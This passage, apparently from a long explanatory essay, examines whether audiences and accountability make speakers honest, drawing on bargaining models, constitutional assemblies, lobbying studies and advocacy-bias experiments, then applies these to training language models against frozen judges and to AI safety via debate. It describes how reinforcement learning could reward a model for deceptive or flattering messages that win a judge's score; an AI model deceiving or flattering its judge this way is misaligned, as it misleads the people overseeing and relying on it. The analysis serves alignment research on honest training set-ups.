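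In *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Michaelian questioned how effective vigilance is against dishonesty. The reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. If the reply is right, this is a problem for many training set-ups. Human speakers and listeners adapt to each other, but Cheng and You froze their listener, as Kenton and colleagues froze their judge, so the speaker can try repeatedly to persuade a listener that never becomes more vigilant. If honesty instead comes mostly from speakers themselves, a model will have only as much of it as its earlier training supplied.

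### An illustration: dividing 100 units

An invented example can show how the pressure toward fairness and the temptation to lie interact. A speaker proposes how to divide 100 units among itself and three groups, each of which accepts any offer of at least 20. If the speaker needs only two groups to agree, it offers those two 20 each, gives the third nothing and keeps 60. If all three must agree, it offers each of them 20 and keeps 40.

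Now suppose the speaker can lie, perhaps by understating how much there is to divide, and that the lie halves what each group will accept. The speaker then gives away 20 and keeps 80 if it needs two groups, or gives away 30 and keeps 70 if it needs three. But with probability *p* someone discovers the lie and the speaker loses everything. On average, lying therefore gets the speaker 80(1 − p) when it needs two groups, compared with 60 for honesty, and 70(1 − p) when it needs three, compared with 40.

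| Who must agree | Speaker keeps if honest | Speaker keeps if an undetected lie works | Lying pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three groups (majority) | 60 | 80 | p < 1/4 |
| All three groups (unanimity) | 40 | 70 | p < 3/7, or about 0.43 |

Unanimity achieves some of what Habermas and Scanlon would hope for. The group that got nothing now gets 20, because it can refuse. The speaker still takes twice as much as anyone else, so the group is included but falls well short of equal treatment. But unanimity also makes lying more attractive, because the lie saves 10 for every group the speaker has to satisfy, and the speaker has less honest income to lose. If *p* is 0.3, the speaker tells the truth under majority rule, where honesty brings in 60 and lying would bring in 56 on average, but lies under unanimity, where honesty would bring in 40 and lying brings in 49 on average.

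Raising the amount each group demands has the same effect as raising the number of groups the speaker must persuade. If the speaker needed only two groups but each demanded 30, it would keep 40 by being honest and 70 by lying, the same as under unanimity. The speaker doesn't need to calculate any of this. If a model's honest messages earn 40 on average and its deceptive ones earn 49, reinforcement learning will make the deceptive ones more common.

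### What changes the temptation

The example treats *p* as fixed, but a wider audience may be more likely to catch a lie. Suppose each group the speaker addresses has the same independent chance *c* of spotting it. Under majority rule, two groups must miss the lie, so lying benefits the speaker when (1 − c)² > 3/4, or *c* is below about 13%. Under unanimity, all three must miss it, so lying benefits the speaker when (1 − c)³ > 4/7, or *c* is below about 17%. The extra group therefore makes the gap between the two rules considerably smaller but doesn't close it.

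In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) found a similar problem with unanimity, but with a different cause. In their model, three jurors each privately see one piece of evidence, which points to guilt or innocence and may be misleading. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while severe jurors want to convict if any of them does. Before voting, the jurors tell one another what they saw, but nobody can check whether the others are telling the truth.

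Under unanimity, a severe juror whose own evidence points to innocence risks nothing by reporting guilt, because she can still vote to block the conviction if the others' reports convince her that the defendant should go free. Under majority rule she has no veto, so her lie might lead two other severe jurors to convict someone she would want to acquit. That risk can keep her honest if she doesn't know how the others lean. By the model's formula, if each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time, she does best to tell the truth as long as the chance that any other juror is cautious is below about 64%.

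These results depend on claims that nobody can verify. In *Deliberation with Evidence*, Mathis (2011) let the members of such a committee support their claims with verifiable evidence, and the result reversed, with unanimity becoming the only rule that always led members to share everything they knew. So requiring everyone's consent is a much safer way to encourage fairness when people can check what they hear. For instance, a trainer who scores a proposal by its least satisfied group should also give that group the documents it needs to check the proposal's claims.

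An opponent can do the checking for them. Under majority rule, the excluded group in the division example has an incentive to expose the lie. If it also hears the speaker's case, and is as likely as the others to spot the deception, the speaker gains from lying only when *c* is below about 9%. In *All Men Are Liars*, a defence of democratic discussion, Mackie uses economic models of persuasion to argue more generally that when speakers have opposed interests and can refute one another's false claims, an uninformed listener can find the truth by believing whatever nobody refutes. This fails if both speakers gain from the same falsehood, or if one of them never gets to reply. Timing also matters. In *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, Hafer and Landa (2015) found that debate rules can always give speakers a reason to reveal everything before voting begins, and that a key condition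 is letting them restart the debate before every vote.

Repeated meetings also discourage lying, except at the last one. Suppose the speaker needs two groups, will make two proposals, and loses the second round as well if someone catches it lying in the first. With *p* at 0.2, the speaker gets about 115 on average by lying both times, 120 by being honest both times, and 124 by telling the truth first and lying second. Mackie describes a lobbyist who does much the same, building a reputation for accuracy and then exploiting it when a sufficiently important vote comes along. If a judge scores each of a model's debates separately, being caught lying in one doesn't affect the model's score in the next, so repetition doesn't discourage it from lying.

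Speaking in public can make people more honest or less. Mackie describes how two audiences who wouldn't believe a politician's promises in private may believe her when both are listening, since she can't then promise them incompatible things. But a professor who would privately tell an employer that a friend is incompetent may lie about it when the friend is in the room. Adding a listener makes a speaker more honest only if she has more to lose from deceiving the larger audience than from telling it the truth.

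### What the arithmetic leaves out

The speaker in the example doesn't mind lying, but many people do, and even a moderate dislike changes the result. If lying felt as bad to the speaker as losing 20 units, it would never lie under majority rule, even with no risk of discovery. Under unanimity, lying would have to feel as bad as losing 30 units. Experiments on cooperation suggest that people are less calculating than the example assumes. Mackie cites a review of three decades of experiments in which each person did best by betraying the group. If people were purely self-interested, nobody would cooperate and talking beforehand would change nothing. About half of participants cooperated, and discussion and promises both raised the rate substantially. A model may also start with a tendency to avoid false statements. But if lies earn more reward and aren't penalised, training will tend to wear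 that tendency away.

The groups in the example are also too trusting. If they knew that the speaker could gain by lying, they would discount what they were told, and an honest speaker with bad news would suffer along with the liars. Mackie describes a model in which a legislator believes a lobbyist's good news only a third of the time, because the lobbyist sometimes lies. A listener with fixed parameters can't learn this scepticism during training, though a trainer could choose a listener that already has it.

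Finally, the example leaves out honest arguments, but a true and relevant argument can also change what people will accept. Suppose the speaker could show that it had done more of the work, and each group then accepted 15 instead of 20. Honesty would bring in 70 under majority rule and 55 under unanimity. Lying would bring in more on average only if *p* were below 1/8 under majority rule or about 0.21 under unanimity. Sperber and colleagues add that when truth and falsehood work equally well, the truth is usually easier to manage. The temptation to manipulate should therefore be weakest where good arguments are available and the audience can recognise them, and strongest where the speaker has a bad case.

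## Constitution makers and lobbyists arguing in public

In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) compares two eighteenth-century assemblies whose members had interests to protect and had to argue for them. The American delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 kept their debates secret, so each had to convince only the other delegates. The French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91 debated in front of spectators, with the Paris crowds close by. The comparison is a useful check on Elster's idea that an audience makes hypocrites behave better.

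### Philadelphia: two kinds of equality

The small American states wanted every state to have the same number of votes in the Senate, while the large states wanted votes to be proportional to population. Each group wanted the rule that gave it more power, and each called its rule fair. John Dickinson of Delaware said it would be "unfair" to leave some states without a seat in the Senate, while James Madison of Virginia said that any departure from proportional representation was "unjust". As Elster points out, both sides appealed to equality, but the small states meant equality among states and the large ones meant equality among voters.

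Both principles are impartial in form, and each side found one without giving anything up. Elster's imperfection constraint holds that a principle loses its force when it suits the speaker too well, but the constraint seems to have had no effect here.

The small states got their equal votes, but there are several explanations besides the merits of their argument. Before the Convention, Delaware's legislature had instructed its delegates to insist on equality, at the delegates' own request. The Convention also voted by state, so the small states already had equal votes when it decided the question. James Wilson of Pennsylvania complained unsuccessfully about this when a committee took up the question.

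Delegates also threatened each other. On 30 June, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Five days later, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that if persuasion didn't unite the country, the sword would, and that the gallows would finish the work. Both sides later rephrased these threats as warnings. A threat is about what the speaker will do, while a warning is about what will happen anyway. Warnings can therefore pass for reasons, which let delegates keep up the pressure while appearing only to argue.

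A dispute about future states is more encouraging. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman answered that the delegates' children and grandchildren were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. George Mason said that new states must "be treated as equals", and that the delegates shouldn't sacrifice what they knew was right because it might favour states that didn't exist yet. The Convention rejected Gerry's limit. But Sherman appealed to family interest and Mason to fairness, and both opposed the limit, so we can't tell from the result which argument worked.

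Elster counts Mason's speech as a genuine appeal to impartiality. He may be right, since nobody from the future states was there to reward Mason for it. In another debate, though, Mason urged the delegates to protect the poorest citizens, arguing that even affluent families would have poor descendants and so "every selfish motive" recommended it. He could evidently use either kind of argument, and he may have chosen between them based on what he thought his listeners would respond to.

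### Paris: public spirit and fear

The French first quarreled over how to vote. The nobility and the clergy wanted each of the three estates to cast a single vote, which would let them defeat the Third Estate two to one. The Third Estate had as many delegates as the other two combined, so it wanted each delegate to have a vote, which would give it a majority if a few delegates from the other estates joined it. The Assembly adopted the Third Estate's principle of one man, one vote.

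Elster finds that speakers in the debates that followed always argued in terms of the public interest. He finds some very hard bargaining and some exceptionally good discussion in the Philadelphia records, but neither in the French ones. The theory predicts roughly this change in language when an audience is present.

The Assembly's decisions are harder to credit to public reason, because publicity influenced them largely through intimidation. Many delegates' constituents had instructed them to give the King an absolute veto over legislation. The Assembly set such instructions aside so that its members could listen to one another and change their minds. But the radicals then insisted on roll-call votes, which let people circulate lists in Paris of members who had opposed radical measures. According to Elster, many members spoke and voted against their convictions because they feared the consequences,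 and this fear did much to defeat both the absolute veto and a proposed second chamber.

Bargaining also continued away from the debates. In late August 1789, three radical leaders met the moderate Jean-Joseph Mounier and offered him both the absolute veto and the second chamber. In return, the King would lose the right to dissolve the assembly, the second chamber could only delay laws, and regular conventions would revise the constitution. Mounier refused, and went on to lose on both the veto and the second chamber. He later wrote that concessions on a matter of principle would have been wrong, but some historians think he expected to win without making any.

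The Americans had chosen secrecy because they expected publicity to make them stubborn. Madison later explained that members who had committed themselves in public "would have afterwards supposed consistency required them to maintain their ground". This complicates the case for Elster's consistency constraint, because the pressure that stops hypocrites from dropping a principle when it becomes inconvenient can also stop honest people from dropping one that turns out to be mistaken. Elster recommends that committees meet in private and full sessions in public.

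Comparing these two assemblies can't isolate the effect of publicity, because they differed in many other ways. In July 1789, the King had massed troops near Versailles, and Mirabeau told the Assembly that the soldiers might "forget that they are soldiers by contract". The King agreed to send the troops away only after the Bastille fell. The Philadelphia convention had no army outside and no crowd opposing one.

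### Lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm

The political scientist Daniel Naurin found a cleaner test in business lobbyists, who do the same job with and without an audience. He chose environmental policy because private interest (profit) is easy to distinguish from the common interest there. In Sweden, almost all government paperwork is open to the public, so a company writing to a ministry knows that anyone may read its letter. The European Commission long treated such letters as confidential.

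Naurin's *Taking Transparency Seriously* describes two kinds of evidence. He interviewed consultants in 18 sessions across Brussels and Stockholm and gave them all nearly the same invented client, a road transport organisation that wanted to stop or soften an environmental proposal. The Brussels consultants explained how they would advise it to lobby the Commission, and the Stockholm consultants explained how they would advise it to lobby the Swedish ministries.

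He also collected about 70 letters that companies and business associations had sent to Commission officials. The writers had expected these to stay confidential, but the Commission applied a 2001 public-access law to older letters too. The letters are unusually good evidence because their writers can't have been trying to impress readers they didn't expect. Naurin compared them with letters to Swedish ministries from the same industries (chemicals, transport and electronic equipment).

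Naurin reports in *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?* that industry lobbyists tended to press selfish group interests harder in public than in private. If publicity civilises people, the reverse should hold, and the lobbyists' private letters to Brussels should contain more arguments of the form "choose this policy because it is good for us" than their public statements.

Even in the most secretive meetings, successful lobbyists gave reasons instead of making threats or offering deals. Naurin (2007), in *Deliberation behind closed doors*, concludes that the positive force of publicity "seems to be overrated", but that business lobbyists have to adapt to the norms of the forum even when nobody is watching. A likely reason is that an official who accepts a lobbyist's proposal has to defend it to colleagues and ministers, and can't do so just by saying that the industry wants it.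 If so, a single listener who must justify decisions to others can exert some of the pressure that theorists expected from the public.

Lobbyists have become skilled at meeting this demand. Raknes and Ihlen (2020), in *Self-interest in new wrapping*, examine how lobbyists try to combine a client's private interest with an appeal to the public interest. Camilla Nothhaft, who observed lobbyists and politicians closely, found that lobbyists also try to appear as equals who share the politician's interests, and want the politician to see them as a helpful friend (Örebro University, *EU lobbyists as behind-the-scenes political friends*). A lobbyist who adapts to a listener like this may become more agreeable without becoming any fairer to people who aren't part of the conversation.

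Naurin thinks publicity makes lobbyists more selfish because of who is watching. Theorists who expect publicity to civilise politics assume an audience of citizens who want to hear about the common good, while negotiation theorists assume an audience of constituents who have already decided what they want and are checking that their representative is fighting for it. A trade association's members fund it, and a public letter shows them what it is doing for them. Naurin (2007), in *Backstage behaviour?*, finds that the results support the negotiation theorists, although their theory doesn't explain why lobbyists argue as they do in private.

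Naurin matched his cases carefully, but Brussels and Stockholm still differ in more than openness, and the interviews record what consultants would advise rather than what their clients did. The Swedish letters may also not have been very public. Naurin defines publicity by how varied the audience is, so a speech to a thousand like-minded members is less public than one to fifty people who include opponents and independent experts. Anyone may read a letter in a ministry's files, but few people will, and the association's own members have more reason to than most. The study may therefore be better evidence of how lobbyists argue when their own side can listen in than of how they argue before a mixed audience. Naurin would reply that the mere risk of wider exposure can change behaviour.

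### How an audience hardens positions

Suppose the landlord from the deposit dispute had always planned to repaint, and the tenant needs money by Friday for her next flat. If each can safely admit this in private, they might agree on £500 today. If they negotiate in front of a landlords' association instead, the landlord can't concede that fading is ordinary wear without angering the other members, and the tenant won't reveal that she is desperate. Both may end up worse off than in private.

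Drawing on negotiation theory, Naurin argues that a deal that benefits everyone at the table depends on people sharing private information, thinking aloud and dropping ideas that don't work, and that politicians who do this in public look weak. Publicity also makes open threats and trades embarrassing. Elster had concluded that people would therefore argue more. Naurin objects that arguing means trying to change the other side's mind, and that an audience gives people less reason to try. They still use arguments, but address them to the spectators, which he calls public relations. Emotional speeches also become more tempting because there are more people to stir.

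David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* turns a similar worry into a game-theoretic model. The model predicts that when negotiators meet in public, they take more uncompromising positions and their talks break down more often. Stasavage finds support for it in eighteenth-century disputes over opening national parliaments and in the more recent dispute over opening the European Union's Council of Ministers, where national governments negotiate.

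Negotiators can also respond by moving the real discussion elsewhere. Margot Wallström, a vice-president of the Commission, said that after the Council opened some of its meetings, the important compromises happened over lunches and dinners. Two scholars of the Council claimed that cameras had changed only the time and place of the real negotiations, though Naurin notes that they gave no data. There is a little more evidence from Swedish local government. In 2001, 49 municipalities routinely held open committee meetings, 54 did so occasionally and 186 kept theirs closed. Some that had opened their meetings reportedly closed them again because the discussions had become too stiff.

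Pitseys, who advised negotiators during the Belgian state reform talks of 2010–11, accepts much of this in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* and still defends open debate. He argues that publicity can encourage crowd-pleasing speeches and conformity, but that secrecy can too, and that nobody can prove publicity is worse. He adds that citizens couldn't reasonably let the negotiators decide whether secrecy improves their work. This is a good argument for open government, but it doesn't show that publicity makes people more impartial, because it would hold even if publicity never did.

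### From speeches to motives

To go beyond selected episodes, researchers have to score speeches systematically. The best-known attempt is the Discourse Quality Index of Jürg Steiner and colleagues, which rates parliamentary speeches on features such as how fully the speaker justifies a demand. Naurin calls it the most ambitious effort of its kind but thinks it measures too many things at once. In particular, it doesn't clearly separate "this policy is best for the public, for the following reason" from "if you give us this, we'll give you that". A committee could therefore score well for finding a clever trade, even if no member had argued from a principle everyone could accept.

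Better scoring would still measure only what people say. Elster's strongest evidence of impartial motives comes from decisions that went against the interests of the people who made them. The French delegates adopted Robespierre's proposal to bar themselves from sitting in the next legislature. After Communism fell in Czechoslovakia in 1989, Václav Havel's movement could have swept the first elections under majority voting, but it chose a proportional system because it wanted every political tendency in parliament, including the Communists. These choices are evidence about conduct, but they don't show that having to justify themselves made anyone impartial. Havel and his colleagues may have held those values long before they had to defend an electoral law.

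Arguing may change the people who do it. Raknes, who studied lobbying of the Norwegian parliament's energy and environment committee between 2014 and 2020, treats lobbying as transforming both sides and bringing them closer together. But a researcher would need to know what lobbyists cared about before they took the job to show that they had come to care more about the public interest. Otherwise, the explanation could be that people who already share a committee's values are more likely to lobby it.

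Naurin proposed isolating the effect of publicity by comparing open and closed meetings of the same kind of body. He planned to observe the Council of Ministers and Swedish municipal committees, and to survey the chairs and vice-chairs of 180 of the municipal committees. This would remove most of the differences between Brussels and Stockholm from the comparison. But the municipalities chose whether to open their meetings, and those with the fewest disagreements may have been the most willing. If members had also settled the difficult questions over lunch beforehand, the open meetings would look more principled than the closed ones because the bargaining was already over.

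## Experiments on people who must justify or advocate

Naurin could not choose which meetings were open and which were closed. A laboratory experimenter can randomly assign who faces an audience, what that audience thinks and which side each person argues. The experimenter can also ask people in private what they believe and pay them for being right, which historians cannot do with the delegates at Philadelphia.

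### Answering to an audience

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent much of his career studying accountability, by which he means pressure to justify one's views to others. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, he assumed that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. The easiest way to do this is to learn what the audience thinks and agree with it.

In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, students wrote down their thoughts on affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending, and then gave their opinions. Some answered in confidence. Others expected to justify their answers to a listener, whom the experimenter described as liberal, described as conservative or didn't describe at all. Students who knew the listener's politics moved their opinions towards the listener's, and their thinking was no more complex than that of students who answered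 in confidence. Students who knew nothing about the listener wrote more complex thoughts and paid more attention to both sides. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, because people who can't guess which objection they will face have to consider several.

This result is the most encouraging one for the philosophers. Suppose the tenant has to write about her deposit to a stranger who might be a landlord or a tenant. She can't flatter the reader because she doesn't know which they are, so she does best to look for reasons that both landlords and tenants would accept, much as Hume said speakers must.

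But coders score complexity from text. Tetlock explained in an interview with Beck (2017) that they give a politician's speech a higher score when it is full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". Someone can write "however" without having taken the other side seriously. Even a person who has thought through every objection may only be better prepared to defend a selfish position.

The benefit also depends on when people learn that they must explain their views. Those who learn this after committing to a view tend to look for reasons why they were right. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt condenses Tetlock's work into three conditions for even-handed thought. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable to an audience. They must not know the audience's views, and they must believe that the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

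Real audiences rarely meet all of these conditions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to establish when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Hall (2015) repeats in a later review that accountability can reduce or worsen biases, and lists studies in which accountable people stereotyped more by age or produced flawed performance evaluations. Tetlock's own summary, on the Association for Psychological Science website, is that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

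Professionals usually know quite well what their bosses and clients want. In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever their main constituency would find acceptable.

It is harder to tell whether an audience changes people's minds or only their answers. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts treats these as separate effects, and says that small changes in who analysts answer to could produce either. Some shifts towards a known audience's views are certainly shallow. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band" shifts, in which people's opinions move towards the listener's and later return to where they were. This is the human form of sycophancy, and a researcher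 who measured opinions only while the listener mattered would mistake it for a change of mind.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

A lawyer or a competitive debater doesn't choose what to defend, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of arguing on belief. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The organisers announce a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and randomly assign each team to propose or oppose it. The teams then have 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. The debaters filled in one survey just before they spoke and another after the hour-long debate, before they learned who had won.

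In the surveys, debaters first estimated the probability that a factual claim helpful to one side was true, such as the claim that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. They also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the *other* debates on the same motion, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own talent. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side. The researchers paid prizes for accurate estimates, so debaters who skewed their estimates out of team loyalty reduced their chance of winning one.

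At the start of the tournament, future proposers and opposers held the same factual beliefs on average. The gaps below opened after the lottery.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the proposing side's case (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation (nine steps) | 0.10 of a step, not distinguishable from zero | 0.20 of a step |

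About half of the apparent rise in confidence comes from a change of sample. The second figure covers only the online tournaments, where the gap was 6.9 beforehand. The remaining rise of about one point is too small to distinguish from chance.

So fifteen minutes of preparing a case was enough to shift what people sincerely believed about the world. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Neither did an hour of listening to the other side, although the debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). The debate did reduce the effect of people's own politics. Having politics that suited the proposing side shifted factual beliefs by 4.6 points before the debate, but only 1.4 points afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that a bias persists when the debate keeps reinforcing the goal behind it, which it often didn't do for political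 goals because many speakers were arguing against their own politics. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides was still about 80% of its size just after the debate.

More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on facts as less experienced ones, but were just as confident in their assigned case. The adjudicators knew that this bias occurs. They predicted a gap in factual beliefs online of 10.5 points, and the actual gap was 7.8.

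I put more weight on these numbers than on the larger ones from laboratories, where the average effect was nearly five times as big. Schwardmann and colleagues think that publication bias, or a preference for polarising topics, may explain part of the difference. In a well-known 1995 laboratory study by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs bargained over a settlement in an invented lawsuit. Some learned which side they were on before reading the case file, and others only afterwards. Those who knew first disagreed more about what a fair settlement would be, by about 1.09 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the study in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found a smaller effect, about 0.65. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was so much smaller than in the original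 that the combined statistics leaned towards no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments explained all of the drop in settlements they observed.

### Advocates who already know the truth

Schwardmann and colleagues argue that part of the bias arises because debaters spend their preparation thinking of arguments for their own side and then fail to account for that. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who compose no arguments also show the bias.

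Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, ran ten experiments with 3,104 participants. In the first, people read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million, and were told whether he had done it. In the innocent version, he had given the money to a children's hospital and hackers had altered the records. A lottery then assigned each participant to prosecute or defend him, with $10 for the five best in each role. The task was trivial. Whenever Harrison's photograph appeared above the word "guilty", defenders had two seconds to remove the word by pressing the space bar, and prosecutors did the same with "innocent".

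Participants also judged whether small deeds, such as returning extra change to a cashier or stealing an unlocked bicycle, reflected Harrison's true self. Across the ten experiments, merely having an incentive to advocate changed people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The bias persisted when participants were paid for accurate beliefs, and it appeared among professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it. In one experiment, Melnikoff and Strohminger warned participants that the role might bias them and made them confirm that they needed fair opinions to succeed. The researchers conclude that people can't choose to keep advocacy out of their judgement.

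Holger Spamann (2024) found a similar result in a classroom exercise with law students. Within 40 minutes, their predictions about a case favoured the side they had to argue. Reminding them that a prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy made no difference. *Bias in the courtroom* (Barney, 2013) describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose job is to be neutral, assessed sexually violent offenders. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to see a higher risk of reoffending than those who thought they were working for the defence.

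Arguing a position does change people's judgement, as Elster's psychological premise requires, but it shifts their judgement towards the side they were assigned. A barrister who spends a week arguing that landlords may charge for faded paint will probably end the week slightly more convinced of it, even if the principle in the speech sounded impartial. The effect on values is less certain than the effect on factual beliefs, because the donations barely changed.

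### Picking the principle that pays

When money is at stake, people take sides without being assigned one. In *Equity or equality?* (DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2014), pairs of people copied out text for a reward. The Typist copied three paragraphs and the Checker copied one of them, and they earned the money if their versions matched. The Typist then chose between splitting it equally and splitting it 75/25, in proportion to the work.

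Most Typists took the 75%. They also rated the proportional rule as fairer and more moral, while Checkers said the same of equal shares. Both rules are impartial in form, like the two kinds of equality at Philadelphia, but each group endorsed the one that paid it more. The researchers had asked some people for their views before assigning the roles, and those views changed within minutes.

In the last experiment, both partners copied a single paragraph, so the Typist could no longer cite extra work to justify a larger share. According to Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* (2014), 78% of Typists split the money equally, and their moral judgements no longer shifted in their own favour. This is good evidence for Elster's claim that a selfish person needs a respectable principle, and gives up money when there isn't one. The evidence is limited, however,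 because the experimenters offered only two rules. In a real dispute, with hundreds of available principles, a Typist might have found another one that justified taking more, such as that whoever divides the money deserves something for doing it.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in different games. *Egocentric Fairness Perception* (2014) replicates people's self-serving choice between equality and proportionality in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. In *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023) used a procedure that seemed to depend on what participants did but was random. Participants' belief in its legitimacy depended on whether they had won.

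None of this shows what happens once the person has nothing left to gain, which is the case that matters for a judge. *Fair Shares and Selective Attention* (Amasino, Pace and van der Weele, 2021) tested that directly. Participants earned money by solving small tasks, and a lottery tripled the pay per correct answer for half of them. Some then divided a series of joint earnings between themselves and a partner with the other pay rate. The researchers chose the pairings so that each divider had outperformed the partner half the time, so neither pay group deserved more on merit.

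When dividers could look freely at how the money had come about, the lucky ones kept 61.5% on average, while the unlucky ones gave their lucky partners 50.4%. Both groups then divided money between two strangers, one lucky and one unlucky, for a flat fee, so the split didn't affect their own pay. Dividers who had been lucky gave the lucky stranger 56.3%, against 52.0% from those who had been unlucky. A gap of about 4 points therefore remained when dividers had nothing to gain, down from about 11.

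Attention seems to be part of the reason. Before each decision, dividers had six seconds to uncover boxes showing either how many answers each person had got right or how much money each had brought in. Lucky dividers spent relatively longer on the money, which depended partly on luck. In a version where the researchers controlled how long each box stayed open, lucky dividers kept 59.1% when they could look longer at correct answers and 64.1% when they could look longer at money. A person can therefore become partial by habitually looking at the facts that favour one side, and carry the habit into cases where they have no stake. The role-swap test could easily miss this, because a person with this habit might treat any two named strangers alike and still favour whoever had the higher pay rate.

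Giving reasons can also change what people do with their own money. *Fairness Views, Equal Sharing, and Contributions in Team Production* (2026) randomly assigned participants to write reasons why equal sharing is fair or reasons why it is unfair. They then chose how much to put into a common account whose returns everyone shared equally. Those who had argued for equal sharing put in more than those who had argued against it, which supports the conduct link in both directions. Few other results here bear on that link. Part of the effect may have come from participants inferring from the prompts what the experimenter had in mind.

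### Arguing in groups

All these people reasoned alone or with teammates who wanted the same thing. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that argument works better when people who disagree can answer one another. Their favourite evidence is the selection task, the card puzzle that people solved more often when the rule insulted their own group. In the usual version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, most people turn over E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

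*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) collects three comparisons between individuals and groups. Individuals solved the puzzle 9%, 9% and 20% of the time, and groups solved it 70%, 50% and 63% of the time. In the first comparison, a group of six would include someone who could solve the puzzle alone only about 43% of the time (1 − 0.91⁶), so the best member persuading the rest can't account for the 70% success rate. The discussion must have produced correct answers that no member would have reached alone. Most of these studies used Western participants, which limits how far the results generalise.

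Groups also do better at some less artificial tasks. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, people judged how far emissions must fall to stabilise atmospheric carbon dioxide, a reduction that individuals tend to underestimate. Ten minutes of discussion among four people significantly raised the success rate, while ten minutes of thinking alone or talking in pairs did not. *Thinking together* (2026) compares group discussion with writing out an argument alone and finds that discussion helps people recognise fake news. It also lists studies in which discussion improved medical diagnoses and judicial decisions.

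I doubt that the card results extend far into ethics, because they depend on the group sharing a way to demonstrate that an answer is correct. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes this condition, under which one person who is right can convert a mistaken majority. Anyone can check the answer about the 7, but no such check can show that £600 matters more to the tenant than to the landlord.

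Some parts of a moral dispute can be demonstrated, though. A group can settle whether paint fades in an empty flat. It can also show a member that he is contradicting himself if he demanded the opposite rule last year, when he was the tenant. Argument should therefore work better for exposing double standards than for choosing between consistent principles, such as contractualism and utilitarianism. But someone in the group has to want to expose the double standards. When members already agree, discussion tends to push them further the way they were leaning, which Mercier and Sperber attribute to a shortage of counterarguments.

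### An analogy with training

A language model doesn't need money or have teammates to please, so these results apply to its training only by analogy. They are still useful for guessing which details of a training set-up matter.

Even if the trainer never tells the model anything about the judge, the model can learn the judge's preferences from the scores it gives to thousands of answers. After enough updates, the model is in the position of Tetlock's students who knew the listener's politics, rather than those who didn't, and the easiest response is to agree. The trainer could instead draw the judge for each answer from a pool of judges with opposed views, without revealing which one was drawn. That would at least make flattery harder, although the model might respond with bland wording that offends nobody.

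Assigning sides raises a different worry, because a debater who defends the landlord comes away more convinced that the landlord is right. A model in training defends landlords in half its debates and tenants in the other half, so the effects on its parameters may cancel out. But it may still favor the landlord within a single conversation, because the five paragraphs it just wrote for the landlord are still part of its input. A tester can separate this effect from a lasting change in the parameters by asking for a verdict right after the debate and again in a new conversation. The tester also needs a baseline from a model that never debated, just as Schwardmann and colleagues used adjudicators as a baseline for their debaters.

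The order in which people learn things may matter too. Bargainers in Babcock and colleagues' study read the evidence more fairly when they didn't yet know which side they were on, so a trainer could show the model the whole deposit file before telling it whom to represent. Similarly, a model that must state its verdict first writes every reason with the verdict already on the page, like a person defending a commitment. Asking for the reasons first avoids this only if the verdict depends on them, which the trainer can test by changing a reason and seeing whether the verdict changes.

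## Training models to win debates before a judge

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed tournament debaters who were randomly assigned sides and then came to believe them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI models on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. In their version, the models choose their own answers, and can even choose the same one, so neither has to defend a claim it could tell was false. The researchers hoped that if two equally capable models searched for flaws in each other's answers, honesty would become the winning strategy.

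### Why lying might be harder than catching a lie

Both players see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which player said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The debate is needed only during training, because afterwards the model can give the answer it would have opened with.

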